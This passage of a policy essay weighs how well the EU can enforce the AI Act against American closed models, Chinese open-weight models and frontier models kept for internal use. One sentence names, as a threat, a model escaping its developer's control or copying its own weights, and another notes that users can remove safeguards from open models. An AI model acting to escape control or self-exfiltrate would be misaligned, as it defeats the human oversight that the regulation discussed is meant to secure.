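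Google's fine was almost exactly the maximum that the hypothetical developer could face, so the Commission is evidently willing to demand that much from an American company. But Google could pay and keep selling in Europe. Forcing an American AI company to withdraw its flagship model would provoke the US government more, especially since it treats these models as a matter of national security.

### Models that anyone can download

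Exclusion works by cutting off a developer's revenue, so it fails against a developer that earns nothing in Europe. *Free, Open, and Untouchable?* (Cerqueira Da Costa, 2026) applies this argument to open-weight models from developers without a European office, such as the Chinese models DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. The EU has no assets to seize or sales to stop, and the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. By the paper's figures, 88% of Chinese open models are accessible in the EU, but only 12% come with basic information on their training data.

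The AI Act also covers free models, but it is difficult to enforce against their developers. Five European regulators fined the American facial recognition company Clearview AI a total of about €100 million under privacy law, and Cerqueira Da Costa reports that the company has refused to pay.

The threat is weakest against a company that publishes its weights and does no other business in Europe. His examples don't all fit that description equally well. Alibaba, which develops Qwen, also sells goods to Europeans through AliExpress, so it has European business to protect. Chinese developers that sell access to their models would also lose their European sales if they were excluded.

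Italian authorities banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours of its launch in January 2025, but the model's weights could still be downloaded, including from Hugging Face. CEPS therefore suggests giving legal duties to the platforms that distribute models. This could work with ordinary businesses, because they want a reliable source and most would have to rent the computers needed to run a large model. It would do little to stop criminals, who can get copies elsewhere and are the main reason for worrying about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

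Open models also make it riskier to ban closed ones. CEPS cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which the best closed model led the best open one by only 3.3% on a popular ranking. If the Commission withdrew a closed American model from the European market, some customers would switch to an open one they could download. CEPS notes that DeepSeek's models have had weaker safeguards, and users can remove safeguards from any open model. A ban intended to reduce risk could increase it, unless the closed model was much more dangerous than its open substitutes.

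### Models that never go on sale

A developer can also keep its most capable model for its own researchers. Excluding that model from the European market would have no effect, because it has no customers there. In the invented case, the developer would keep the whole €2.4 billion from its other models while using its strongest one in California to write code and design its successors. The Commission probably also has no legal basis for action unless the internal use itself counts as placing the model on the market.

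The Commission still has some indirect influence. When the developer later sells a product that the internal model helped to build, the developer has to assess that product's risks, and the AI Office can ask how the product was made. But by then the internal model may have been running for months. If the main danger is that a model escapes its developer's control or copies its own weights, the harm could happen before there is anything on the European market to withdraw.

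Strict enforcement could even make this problem worse. If the Commission blocked a model that its developer considered safe enough to use, the developer would lose European sales but could keep using the model for research. It might also release its next model later, or only outside Europe. The AI Office would then know less about that model than if it were on sale in the EU, because the developer would no longer owe the office a model report.
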